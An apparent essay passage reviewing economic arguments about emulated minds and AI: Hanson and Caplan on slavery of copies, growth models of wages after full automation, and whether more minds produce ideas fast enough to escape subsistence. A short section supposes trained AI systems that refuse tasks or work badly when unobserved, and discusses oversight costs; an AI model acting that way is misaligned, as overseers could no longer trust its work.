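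Hanson got some of the history wrong. He said slaves were about a tenth of the population of the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) replied that they made up at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. He also cited research showing that well-developed credit markets helped Southerners buy slaves. This is a problem for Hanson, who says better credit markets help discourage slavery today and suggests that poor ones may have kept slave owners from accepting debts instead. But Hanson thought the productivity of full control on plantations was a more plausible explanation, and Hansen's correction does not affect it.

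### Whether fear and docility make good workers

Caplan and Hanson agree that competition would select the most productive combination of mind, training and management, but they disagree about what that combination looks like. Hanson responds to Caplan's audit of five pages of *The Age of Em* in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He says that the best evidence is the most productive people alive today, and that those he knows are nothing like robots. He had searched the research on productivity and never found a claim that robot-like or tortured workers did best in modern jobs.

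In his reply to Hanson on *The Age of Em*, Caplan objects that this research covers workers who are free to quit. An employer who hurts a free worker loses the worker, so the research cannot show what pain would do to someone who cannot quit. His example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists worked under threat of death and produced a bomb quickly. He agrees that prisoners in Soviet and Nazi camps produced little, but says the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to maximise output.

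Caplan is right about the limits of research on free workers, but his own example is weak evidence because it is a single project and doesn't separate fear from patriotism, privilege or scientific interest. The history of slavery covers people who could not quit, and owners tended to use rewards for complex jobs. Caplan attributes this partly to owners not knowing whether a worker was lazy or unable to do better. Threats are wasteful without that knowledge, since an owner who threatens to execute everybody below the 90th percentile must kill nine tenths of the workforce. Caplan says an owner of copies would know which workers were lazy.

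Trials on copies would show what a mind can do on a task that others have already done, but they would show much less about a new design or a difficult negotiation, where nobody knows beforehand what a good effort would achieve. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, added that a human owner who checked on ordinary emulations once a day would see them only about once every three or four years of the emulations' time. Owners could use other emulations as overseers, but they would have to trust those overseers.

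The evidence about docility is weaker on both sides. Caplan (2016) argues that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner needn't spend resources on frightening them, and notes that slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, replies that docility would be worth so much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Slaves would then be at a disadvantage against free workers, either because they rebelled or because they were extremely docile, since docile people seem badly suited to work that needs initiative or persuasion. He found no data on docility in slaves. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which is correlated with agreeableness but more strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. These are averages across ordinary people, so an owner choosing one person to copy a million times could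 look for a rare exception.

Caplan's evidence on whether humans would sympathise with emulations comes largely from episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people stop caring about a character when they learn it is a machine. Hanson has no direct evidence either, and he allows that attitudes to slavery might change. He also admits that if the law permitted slavery, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every job for which slaves were more efficient.

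A reader of Hanson's post on slavery observed that workers earning barely more than subsistence are hardly worth enslaving. If hardware costs $1,000 a year and hiring a free emulation costs $1,100, owning the worker saves at most $100 a year. The cost of guards, or a one-tenth drop in output, would cancel that saving.

By the same arithmetic, slavery would be profitable when free workers refuse low pay. If they hold out for $5,000, an owner saves up to $4,000 on each slave and can undercut them. Refusing low pay therefore protects wages only if nearly every capable mind refuses and the law prevents others from forcing copies to work.

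### AI systems

An AI system receives no wage that it could refuse, because its earnings go to its owner. Training largely determines which tasks it will do. In a 1994 essay, Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner. A footnote extends his warning against treating emulations as property to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

Much of the argument about selection is unnecessary for trained AI systems, because a developer can change the training, whereas investors in emulations would have to find a capable person with unusual values. Training may still partly fail, leaving a system that refuses some tasks or does them badly when nobody is checking. Supervision then adds to the system's running cost, as overseers add to a slave owner's costs. Hanson's reply that docile people make poor creative workers is also weaker for AI, because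 it depends on how traits go together in human personalities. A trained system might combine obedience with initiative, or the two might conflict in machines as well.

For AI, then, the assumption that enough workers would accept the lowest wage becomes an assumption about what the systems' owners will do. The price of the work falls towards the cost of running the systems unless owners or a government limit the number of copies. Humans who compete with these systems can still refuse low pay, but their refusal no longer makes labour scarce.

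## What growth models say about wages once machines can do every job

Forecasts of very low wages often combine two separate claims: that human wages would fall below the cost of a person's food and housing, and that digital workers would earn only enough to cover their own upkeep.

Suppose a human needs $10,000 a year to live and a digital worker costs $1,000 a year to run. If competition drives pay for a job down to $1,000, digital workers earn only their upkeep and humans can't live on the wage. If limits on copying keep pay at $5,000, digital workers earn five times their upkeep, but humans still can't live on the wage. If expensive computers instead raise the cost of running a digital worker to $60,000 a year, it could earn only its upkeep while a human in the same job lived comfortably.

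Growth models usually treat machines as equipment that earns its owner a competitive return, which more or less assumes that competition pushes digital workers' wages down to subsistence. The models differ in what they predict for human wages.

### Hanson's model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a standard growth model and adds machines that can replace workers. Output is

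Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. They add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output, which economists call decreasing returns to scale. Hanson assumes this to keep growth from accelerating without limit.

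Because the inputs multiply one another, ordinary computers make workers more valuable. Intelligent machines enter the model differently:

L = H + U

Here H is human labour and U is the labour of intelligent machines. As in Korinek's formula, adding the two makes them perfect substitutes.

A computer costs P, whether its owner uses it as an ordinary computer or as a worker, and P falls over time. Investors buy computers only if they earn as much as other investments, which requires yearly earnings of

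(I + d) × P

where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. For example, if the interest rate is 5 per cent and prices fall by 35 per cent a year, a $10,000 computer has to earn about $4,000 a year. Of this, $500 is interest and $3,500 makes up for the computer's loss of value. Hanson ignores wear and leaves out electricity.

At first, the wage is too low to justify building a machine worker. But the wage rises with output per person, while the earnings needed to justify one fall with the price of computers. Once the two meet, investors build machine workers until the wage is no higher than (I + d) × P. If the interest rate is steady, wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

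In this model, digital workers earn only the cost of their hardware from the day they appear, when human wages are at their highest. Human wages drop below subsistence only after computers have become much cheaper.

### Hanson's numbers

Hanson chooses values he considers conservative. The exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year.

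With a constant interest rate, steady growth before machine workers appear is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 per cent a year

Once machines do the work, the 0.25 that belonged to human labour joins the 0.02 for computers, and growth becomes

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 per cent a year

Growth rises tenfold because a quarter of the economy now depends on computers instead of a slowly growing human population. Computers keep getting cheaper, and the extra output pays for more of them.

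Hanson also considers a case where people insist on a human for some services, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. He gives these services a constant share of 0.05. The doubling times below are his, and the wage changes follow from his formulas.

| Case | Growth per year | Output doubles in | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years | Rise about 3% a year |
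| Machines do every job | 45% | 18 months | Halve every two years |
| A 0.05 share stays exclusively human | 31% | 27 months | Rise about 30% a year |

The growth of the machine population follows from the same figures. Total pay for labour is a fixed share of output, so it grows by 45 per cent a year, while pay per worker falls by 35 per cent a year. The number of workers must therefore grow by about 80 per cent a year, continuously compounded, which means it doubles roughly every ten months.

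These results depend heavily on computer prices continuing to fall. If prices stopped falling after machine workers arrived, the same formula would give growth of 4.3 per cent a year, no faster than before, and wages would stop falling too. Hanson argued that his growth rates were plausible by citing an earlier projection from long-run history. Its median forecast was that around 2025 the economy would switch to doubling every one to two years. He stressed the large uncertainty, and no such switch had happened by 2026.

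Jobs would probably become automatable at different times. Hanson therefore also models jobs that differ in how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest. The human wage then equals a computer's pay multiplied by the human advantage in the job next in line for automation.

One of his examples ranks jobs by how hard they are to automate, and the human advantage over computers is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. If output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Computer prices would fall to a quarter of their starting level while the human advantage tripled, so human wages would fall to three quarters of theirs. Wages could instead keep rising if the human advantage in the hardest jobs has no upper limit, but if it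 has one, they eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices.

People who live on wages therefore end up much worse off in Hanson's main case. He notes, however, that the incomes of humans who kept a constant share of all capital could rise rapidly.

### Scarce land

Hanson doesn't say what causes decreasing returns. Epoch AI's essay on wages below subsistence, which Matthew Barnett wrote, makes the cause explicit by adding land:

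Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

W stands for land or any other essential fixed factor. Barnett treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace a human in every job, as a huge increase in labour, L. If labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 2^(−c).

How much this matters depends on c. If c is 0.1, each doubling of labour and capital lowers wages by about 7 per cent, and a thousandfold expansion halves them. Doubling A, the level of technology, would then be enough to bring wages back to where they started.

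Barnett predicts that technical progress will eventually slow down, because even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing argument that progress must slow at some point, but wages could still rise for centuries before then.

Barnett nevertheless guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The shorter forecast has to depend on a different mechanism. AI workers might multiply as fast as factories can make chips, while railways and other infrastructure take far longer to build, leaving too little equipment per worker. Barnett calls this version of the argument imprecise, because AI workers could also speed up construction and research.

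In Malthus's model, human subsistence sets a floor under wages. Barnett explains that if AI can do the same work, the floor becomes the cost of the energy an AI worker needs. He expects an AI to need less than a human for the same output, because people tire, forget things and lose concentration. If land can either grow food or power computers, a large enough population of AI workers could make food too expensive for someone who lives on wages.

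A common reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't determine how large the gain is, so a person can have a comparative advantage in some job and still earn too little from it to eat.

### Why a cheap robot need not mean a low wage

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell asks which assumptions are needed for wages to fall. He questions the intuition that nobody will pay a decent wage for work that a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do work that valuable, the owner of a power station can charge a lot for it, so a human who competes with the robot may earn as much as before. For wages to fall across the whole economy, something must make each worker less productive as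 robots multiply.

Suppose first that machines can produce everything without people but people still add something a little different. One of Trammell's examples has

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

where AK is effective capital and BL is effective labour. With B and L both set to 1, raising AK from 1 to 100 raises output from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11. Labour's share of output falls from a half to 9 per cent. So human workers become much better off even though they receive a much smaller part of the total.

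Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find something similar in actual economies. They estimate that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should still raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrial countries. Their result also implies that once labour's share drops below a certain level, further falls lower wages. Their evidence comes from economies that still need human workers, so it can't settle what happens to wages once machines can do every job.

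If robots and humans are perfect substitutes, the complementarity in Trammell's example disappears. Wages can still be high, because robots and humans both use equipment. The wage depends on how much equipment each worker has, which depends on what a robot costs. Suppose equipment earns a third of output. Owners then buy equipment worth half as much as the robots that use it. If a robot that can replace one human costs $200,000, each worker, human or robot, has about $100,000 of equipment. If the robot costs only $2,000, each worker has about $1,000 of equipment, and the wage is nearly 80% lower.

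Hanson's result follows partly from his assumption that computers become cheaper much faster than other capital, which leads investors to keep adding workers faster than equipment. If robots and equipment became cheaper at the same rate, the amount of equipment per worker would not fall.

If robots were perfect substitutes for workers, decreasing returns would reliably lower wages, because more robots would leave each worker with fewer natural resources. Trammell thinks this effect is weak for now, since only a small share of output goes to natural resources. That is a serious problem for a forecast of poverty within decades, but less of one for Barnett's long-run argument. An input can become more important as everything else gets cheaper, so today's share may not predict the share in a much larger economy.

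Trammell identifies another way for wages to fall, which doesn't require scarce land or perfect substitution. In his model, capital works alone in one sector, and people work with tools in the other. If the capital that works alone becomes much more productive, investors move money out of tools for people. In one version of his formula, with capital and labour equally important in the human sector, each doubling of productivity in the machine-only sector cuts the capital people work with to a quarter and halves their wage. Technology for human workers can offset this if it improves fast enough.

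In the comments on the essay, Barnett replied that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly those in his own article. Trammell suggested he might even be more pessimistic than Barnett, because capital could move away from human work. They agree on most of the theory but differ on which assumptions they emphasise.

### Korinek and Suh's threshold

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the period before machines can do everything. They divide human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below some point in this ranking, and only humans can do the rest. Tasks are complements, so a shortage of one kind of work limits the value of all the others.

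Automation at first raises wages. Machines make the automated tasks cheap, and people concentrate on the tasks that remain scarce. But as fewer human-only tasks remain, more people crowd into each of them. Eventually there is no longer enough human-only work to keep everyone there, so some people return to automated tasks and compete directly with machines. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

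(K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)

where K/L is the amount of capital per unit of labour. If K/L is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines do about 83 per cent of tasks and then fall by about 85 per cent before the economy reaches the threshold. Labour can therefore lose its scarcity while humans are still indispensable for some work.

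More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh show that wages can grow for ever if there are always enough harder tasks. In their simulations, wages grow by about 2 per cent a year if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks annually. They grow fastest when machines take over about 9 per cent. At 18 per cent or more, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse.

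They also simulate futures in which machines can do every task. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If many tasks are automated quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

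After full automation, the wage in the model equals what a worker would earn if there were no machines. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, a loss of nearly two thirds. Whether that is below human subsistence depends on how rich workers were to begin with.

Trammell objects to the size of this fall. He argues that an economy with perfect substitutes for labour would still have equipment that makes human workers more productive, so there is no reason to expect wages to fall back to what they would be without machines. He says Korinek and Suh calculate the new wage by making capital and labour perfect substitutes while holding another parameter fixed, and that an equally reasonable choice would produce a completely different wage. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for their choice. The crowding of people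 into fewer tasks is still a good reason to expect lower wages during automation, but the final figure of 0.50 deserves little weight.

Adding a fixed factor such as minerals makes the outlook for wages worse. In a simulation where minerals receive 10 per cent of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though machines never become able to do some tasks. The fixed supply of minerals makes further investment less and less profitable, so capital stops accumulating and can't keep up with automation. The wage ends up equal to the interest and wear on a machine that does one worker's job, which is 0.14 in this simulation.

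A digital worker in that economy would earn exactly its upkeep. Without minerals, the same machine would earn 0.50 a year, although 0.14 would cover its wear and persuade a patient investor to keep it. The difference would go to the machine's owner, and human workers would earn the same 0.50 in either case.

### Restrepo's more hopeful limit

In Restrepo's model, workers end up earning the value of the computing power needed to replace them. As computing power grows, output grows with it but the wage levels off, so labour's share of income can shrink without wages falling. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and, using a 2023 estimate, all the world's computers at about 10^21, enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He considers up to 10^54 operations per second possible in the long run, which would make human labour a negligible part of the economy.

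Better algorithms don't necessarily lower wages. If every job needed half as much computing power, each worker would be worth half as many units of it. But each unit would produce twice as much, so its value would double and the wage would stay the same. Progress that mainly affects one occupation could still hurt the people in it.

Restrepo argues that AGI can't lower workers' combined wages. If a representative group of people moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages there, assuming constant returns to scale. A competitive economy already uses people where they add the most, so their combined wages outside the zone must be at least as high.

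The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of such inputs. He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise, which helps workers only if they own some of the land.

Individual workers can lose even when workers as a group gain. People earn a scarcity premium while only they can do an essential job. If a new algorithm automates the last such job open to people with a particular skill, their wages drop at once to the value of the computing power that could replace them. If automation is limited by computing power rather than algorithms, machines take over jobs more gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition.

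Hanson and Restrepo disagree mainly about what happens to the value of a computer as computers multiply. In Restrepo's model, compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so in the long run an extra unit of computing power adds the same output however many units already exist. In Hanson's model, computers work alongside other capital, returns decrease overall, and investors keep buying computers as their price falls. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and doesn't model what it costs to build. His result is therefore a counterexample to the claim that full automation must impoverish workers, but it doesn't show that workers would avoid poverty if computers became extremely cheap.

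Higher wages in Restrepo's economy would not help digital workers that had to spend them on renting computing power.

### Work that only humans can do

Hanson's case with a 0.05 share for human services is much better for people than his main case. Korinek and Suh find a similar effect for "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which machines could do but society reserves for humans. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. Slowing automation could also raise wages, although the lost output would grow over time.

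Restrepo is less optimistic. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can hold fixed. Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay with humans. Their pay can't rise indefinitely, because at some point it would be worth using computing power to replace them.

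The disagreement is about whether all customers would accept a machine if it were good enough. Restrepo supposes that enough computing power could make up for any missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and matches the best human therapists. Hanson's case requires some customers to insist on a human however good the machine becomes.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) examines how far such a preference could go. In its example, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human performances only one. But as machine-made goods multiply, people gain almost nothing from one more, so they spend more and more of their income on human performances, and labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

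The essay then argues that this probably won't happen. People would keep inventing new things for machines to make, just as soft-drink companies kept inventing alternatives to Coca-Cola. The original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent. Enjoying a human performance also takes time, and people may come to prefer spending that time on something a machine provides.

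Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6 per cent of national output. That figure leaves out teaching, care and other work where people may want a human, so it doesn't refute Hanson's 5 per cent, but a constant share that large is a substantial assumption.

Even so, pay for human-only work need not fall as its share of output shrinks. If that share fell from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent while output per person rose a hundredfold, average pay from this work would be ten times higher. Human-only jobs could keep people well above subsistence if the work was spread widely and didn't go mostly to a few famous performers. These jobs wouldn't raise the pay of digital workers, which would still follow the price of computers.

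### Models from 2026

Recent models mostly give more precise conditions for results that earlier ones suggested. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers wages if AI is a perfect substitute for labour and the supply of other capital is fixed. The earnings of the AI capital fall too, since it does the same work as labour. If AI and labour are complements, more AI raises wages.

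*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) includes in its growth model the data that AI systems need for training. When someone performs a task, the work produces data that can help a machine learn it. If this process eventually automates every task, wages rise for a while and then level off, even though output growth becomes explosive. Wages grow without limit if automation stays partial.

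When tasks complement one another, a shortage of human work usually makes that work more valuable. In one model, however, the shortage also leads the economy to do more of the work that machines haven't mastered, which generates the data needed to automate it. Partial automation can last only if tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another and extra data soon becomes less useful. Even then, every task is eventually automated if data from each task helps machines learn other tasks and these links connect the whole economy. This supports Restrepo's prediction of stagnant wages in a fast-growing economy, rather than Hanson's prediction that wages will keep falling.

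Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat artificial labour as a separate input that works like labour but accumulates like capital. More artificial labour reduces human labour income if it is a close enough substitute for human labour, and raises it if not. They also find that total labour income can shrink near full automation while average income in the remaining human jobs holds steady or rises. Good wages for people who still have jobs would therefore be weak evidence that workers in general are doing well.

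Edhan and Hellman also argue that workers' savings finance part of the investment in machines at first, so automation that cuts labour income too quickly could undermine its own funding. Once the income from machines and other capital is enough to finance further automation, falling wages no longer slow automation down.

In all of these models, wages are only part of human income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much better off through investments and other income.

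The assumptions below determine what happens to human wages. Whether digital workers earn more than their upkeep depends mainly on whether anyone can add more of them and on who owns their hardware.

| Assumption | Human wages tend to fall if | Human wages tend to hold or rise if | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a machine worker | It keeps falling relative to other capital | It falls no faster than the cost of equipment | Hanson, Trammell |
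| Land, energy and minerals | They limit output and technology stops compensating | They matter little, or technology keeps compensating | Epoch AI, Korinek and Suh, Restrepo |
| Human and machine work | They are close substitutes and another input is scarce | They complement each other | Trammell, Edhan and Hellman |
| Direction of investment | Capital moves out of tools for people | Tools for people improve fast enough | Trammell |
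| Pace of automation | It outruns investment | Investment keeps up and hard tasks remain | Korinek and Suh |
| Human-only work | Customers come to accept machines | It keeps a steady share of a growing economy | Hanson, Forethought |

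## Whether more minds produce ideas fast enough to prevent subsistence

Most of the growth models so far assume that technology improves at a rate that doesn't depend on population. But more people invent more. Each new worker takes a share of the available land and energy, but may also have ideas that make everyone else more productive. A world with a trillion emulations might therefore be richer per head than a world with a billion. Hanson acknowledged in his 1994 essay that knowledge seems to grow faster when the population is larger, and that theory alone doesn't settle whether population growth makes people richer or poorer.

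The objection depends on a difference between ideas and other inputs, which *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) illustrates with computers and software. A million workers need a million computers to have one each, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Economists call such goods nonrival. Because ideas are nonrival, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person.

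### Population and invention in history

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer looked for this effect over the very long run. His simplest model assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, and that technology limits population, as in Malthus. A population twice as large then produces twice as many inventions and should grow at twice the percentage rate.

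World population roughly followed this pattern until the 1960s. Annual growth was less than 0.001 per cent before farming, 0.037 per cent between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.073 per cent from then until 1600, and 2 per cent by the 1960s. In 1960 three electrical engineers extrapolated the trend and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth slowed instead, which Kremer attributes to higher incomes.

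The figures for prehistory are mostly guesswork, and something other than population could have sped up invention. Kremer's second test is therefore more interesting. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have made the most progress by the time Columbus sailed.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
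|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 |

The five regions ranked in the same order by level of technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population were unrelated to progress, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

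Five regions are a small sample, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as probably having more wild species suitable for farming. I find Kremer's evidence convincing on the direction of the effect, but whether ideas can prevent subsistence depends on how large the effect is.

### The condition for income to rise

Let income per head be

y = A × (R/N)^b

where A is technology, N is the number of workers and R is a fixed supply of resources such as land. The exponent b measures how much the scarcity of those resources matters. New ideas add to technology each year at the rate

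N^m × A^f

multiplied by a constant, which makes no difference to the result. The exponent m measures how much extra minds contribute. If m is 1, twice as many minds produce twice as many ideas, and if m is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent f describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A negative f means that each discovery makes the next one harder. The usual assumption is that f is below 1, so a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

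Dividing new ideas by the existing stock gives the growth rate of technology, N^m ÷ A^(1−f). For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of workers grows by n per cent a year, the top grows by m × n per cent and the bottom by (1−f) times the growth rate of technology. Technology therefore grows by n × m/(1−f) per cent a year. Crowding meanwhile lowers income by b × n per cent a year, so income per head grows by

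n × (m/(1−f) − b)

Income per head rises only if m/(1−f) is greater than b.

Kremer derives the same condition, as does Jones (1999) in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* Jones describes it as a race between technical progress and the diminishing returns from a fixed supply of land. If progress loses in his model, technology and population still grow forever, but income per head falls to subsistence and no industrial revolution happens.

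The condition doesn't depend on how talented individual researchers are. If emulation let an economy replace all its researchers with copies of the best one, and each copy had ten times as many ideas, technology would reach a higher level, but the long-run growth rate of income would stay the same. Jones makes a similar point in his 2022 review, where he says that education makes researchers better by some amount, but not by a constant percentage every year.

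### What the estimates imply

Most of the recent evidence suggests that ideas have become much harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, Jones estimates in his review that 1−f is about 3 if m is 1. The data mainly pin down the ratio m/(1−f), so if m is lower, 1−f is proportionally lower and the ratio is still about a third.

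If b is 0.2, income per head rises by 0.13 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the number of workers. If b is 0.4, it falls by 0.07 per cent. The population of emulations could grow enormously, so these small effects could add up. During a thousandfold expansion at a steady rate, income per head would rise to 2.5 times its starting level in the first case and fall by 37 per cent in the second.

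So the answer depends on b, and plausible values lie on both sides of a third. Kremer considers a third a generous estimate of land's share of output in poor farming economies. The English estimates from Bouscasse and colleagues started well above a third and ended slightly below it. The share is much smaller today, which favours the optimists, but it could rise again if energy or raw materials became the main limit on the number of computers.

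Estimates of m/(1−f) differ even more.

| Evidence | m/(1−f) |
|---|---|
| Kremer's fit to population history and modern growth | 2 |
| Jones's 1999 simulation of growth since 25,000 BC | 1.5 |
| American productivity and research effort since the 1930s | 0.33 |
| Computer chips since 1971 | 5 |
| Corn and soybean productivity | about 0.15 |

Kremer's figure of 2 would easily satisfy the condition. It rests on the assumption that the modern economy is in a steady state, with productivity growing by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent. Jones's 2022 review gives a good reason to doubt that assumption. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from better education, better use of talent and a rising share of people doing research, none of which can continue indefinitely. If population growth accounts for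 only a fifth of the growth, Kremer's figure falls to roughly 0.4, close to the estimate from modern data.

The figures for single technologies don't apply to the whole economy, because when chips improve, overall productivity rises much less than chip density. The chip figures may still matter here, since an emulation economy would depend far more on chips than on corn.

Using American census data on firms, Ando, Bessen and Wang conclude in *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) that ideas are not getting harder to find. If that were true of the whole economy, 1−f would be close to zero and the condition would hold for any realistic value of b. But a firm's research can raise its measured productivity partly by taking business from rivals, so the finding may not hold for the whole economy.

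Based on the evidence, I think more minds would easily produce ideas fast enough to prevent subsistence in an economy without an important fixed resource, but the odds are close to even in an economy with one. The evidence comes from economies in which humans did the research, so an economy of emulations or AI systems could turn out quite differently.

### When copying speeds up with income

The calculation above assumes that the population grows at a steady rate whatever the income. But investors would make more copies of emulations whenever pay exceeded running cost. If copying were instant, income would stay at subsistence and progress would change only the size of the population.

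In this case, the same condition determines whether population growth speeds up or slows down. With income fixed, A has to grow in proportion to N^b. Substituting this into the growth rate of technology shows that the population's growth rate is proportional to

N^(m − b(1−f))

The exponent is positive exactly when m/(1−f) is greater than b. Suppose m = 1 and 1−f = 3. If b is 0.2, the exponent is 0.4, so a thousandfold increase in workers makes the population grow about 16 times as fast. If b is 0.4, the exponent is −0.2, and the same increase cuts the growth rate to about a quarter of what it was. Population growth then keeps slowing, and income stays at subsistence.

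Kremer's historical data fit an exponent of about 1, which means strong acceleration. In his model, technology eventually improves so fast that the population can't grow quickly enough to absorb the gains, so income per head rises rapidly above subsistence. Humans reached this point at modest growth rates because they reproduce slowly. Emulations would reach it only when technology improved faster than factories could make hardware to run more of them.

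Suppose a population of emulations is growing by 10 per cent a year at subsistence, and its growth rate rises with N^0.4. The table shows when income would start to rise, given different limits on how fast factories can add hardware. All rates are continuously compounded, and the starting figures are invented.

| Fastest possible population growth | Shortest doubling time | Years until income starts to rise | Growth in population by then |
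|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 12.5 | 6-fold |
| 100% a year | 8 months | 22.5 | 320-fold |
| 1,000% a year | 25 days | 24.8 | 100,000-fold |

Faster copying doesn't delay the escape from subsistence much, because growth accelerates so steeply towards the end. But far more minds live at subsistence before the escape. This result assumes that nothing else stops the acceleration first.

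The escape might not help most workers either. Income per head would start to rise because hardware had become the bottleneck, and most of the gain would go to the hardware's owners, as in the earlier example of a million computers.

Human wages rose partly because richer parents chose to have fewer children. In Jones's 1999 model, people with high wages have fewer children and consume more because raising children takes time away from work. Copying an adult emulation requires no child-rearing, and investors rather than parents may decide whether to make the copy. If Hanson is right about selection, there is little reason to expect emulations to copy themselves less as they get richer.

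### Why better technology can leave wages unchanged

Free entry creates a separate difficulty for the optimists. Suppose an emulation costs $1,000 a year to run and a discovery doubles A. Pay rises to $2,000, and investors add copies until pay falls back to $1,000. This takes 32 times as many workers if b is 0.2, and nearly six times as many if b is 0.4. The discovery may be extremely valuable, but it doesn't raise long-run wages.

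This happens whether or not m/(1−f) is greater than b. Wages depend on whether discoveries keep arriving faster than factories can add workers, and a large population helps only by making that more likely. Anyone who relies on ideas to prevent subsistence therefore has to show that progress would be faster than copying, which is much harder than outpacing human birth rates, as human inventors did.

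Discoveries that make emulations cheaper to run would even lower wages, because competition keeps wages near the running cost. Emulations could still cover their costs, but a human doing the same job would earn less.

### Whether copies make good researchers

The argument so far rests on the assumption that one more emulation contributes as much to research as one more human. Copies of a single mind may contribute less, for the same reason Hanson doubted they would do well in creative trades.

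The more similar researchers are, the lower m is. Jones set m at 0.75 for humans in his 1999 model, because if the population suddenly doubled, people would make some of the same discoveries twice. Copies of one physicist would presumably duplicate each other's discoveries more often. If 1−f stays at 3, the condition holds for b = 0.2 only when m is above 0.6, which means that doubling the number of researchers would have to produce at least 52 per cent more ideas. For b = 0.4, m would have to be above 1.2, which means that researchers would have to make one another more productive.

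There is some support for this. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who argued that larger populations allow more specialisation and closer intellectual contact, and noted how much innovation happens in cities. Kremer's own estimate of m is 1.2. Copies could specialise too. If a thousand copies of one chemist each spent ten years on a different class of compounds, they would end up knowing very different things. They might also waste less effort than independent researchers, because a clan could divide the work in advance and share what failed.

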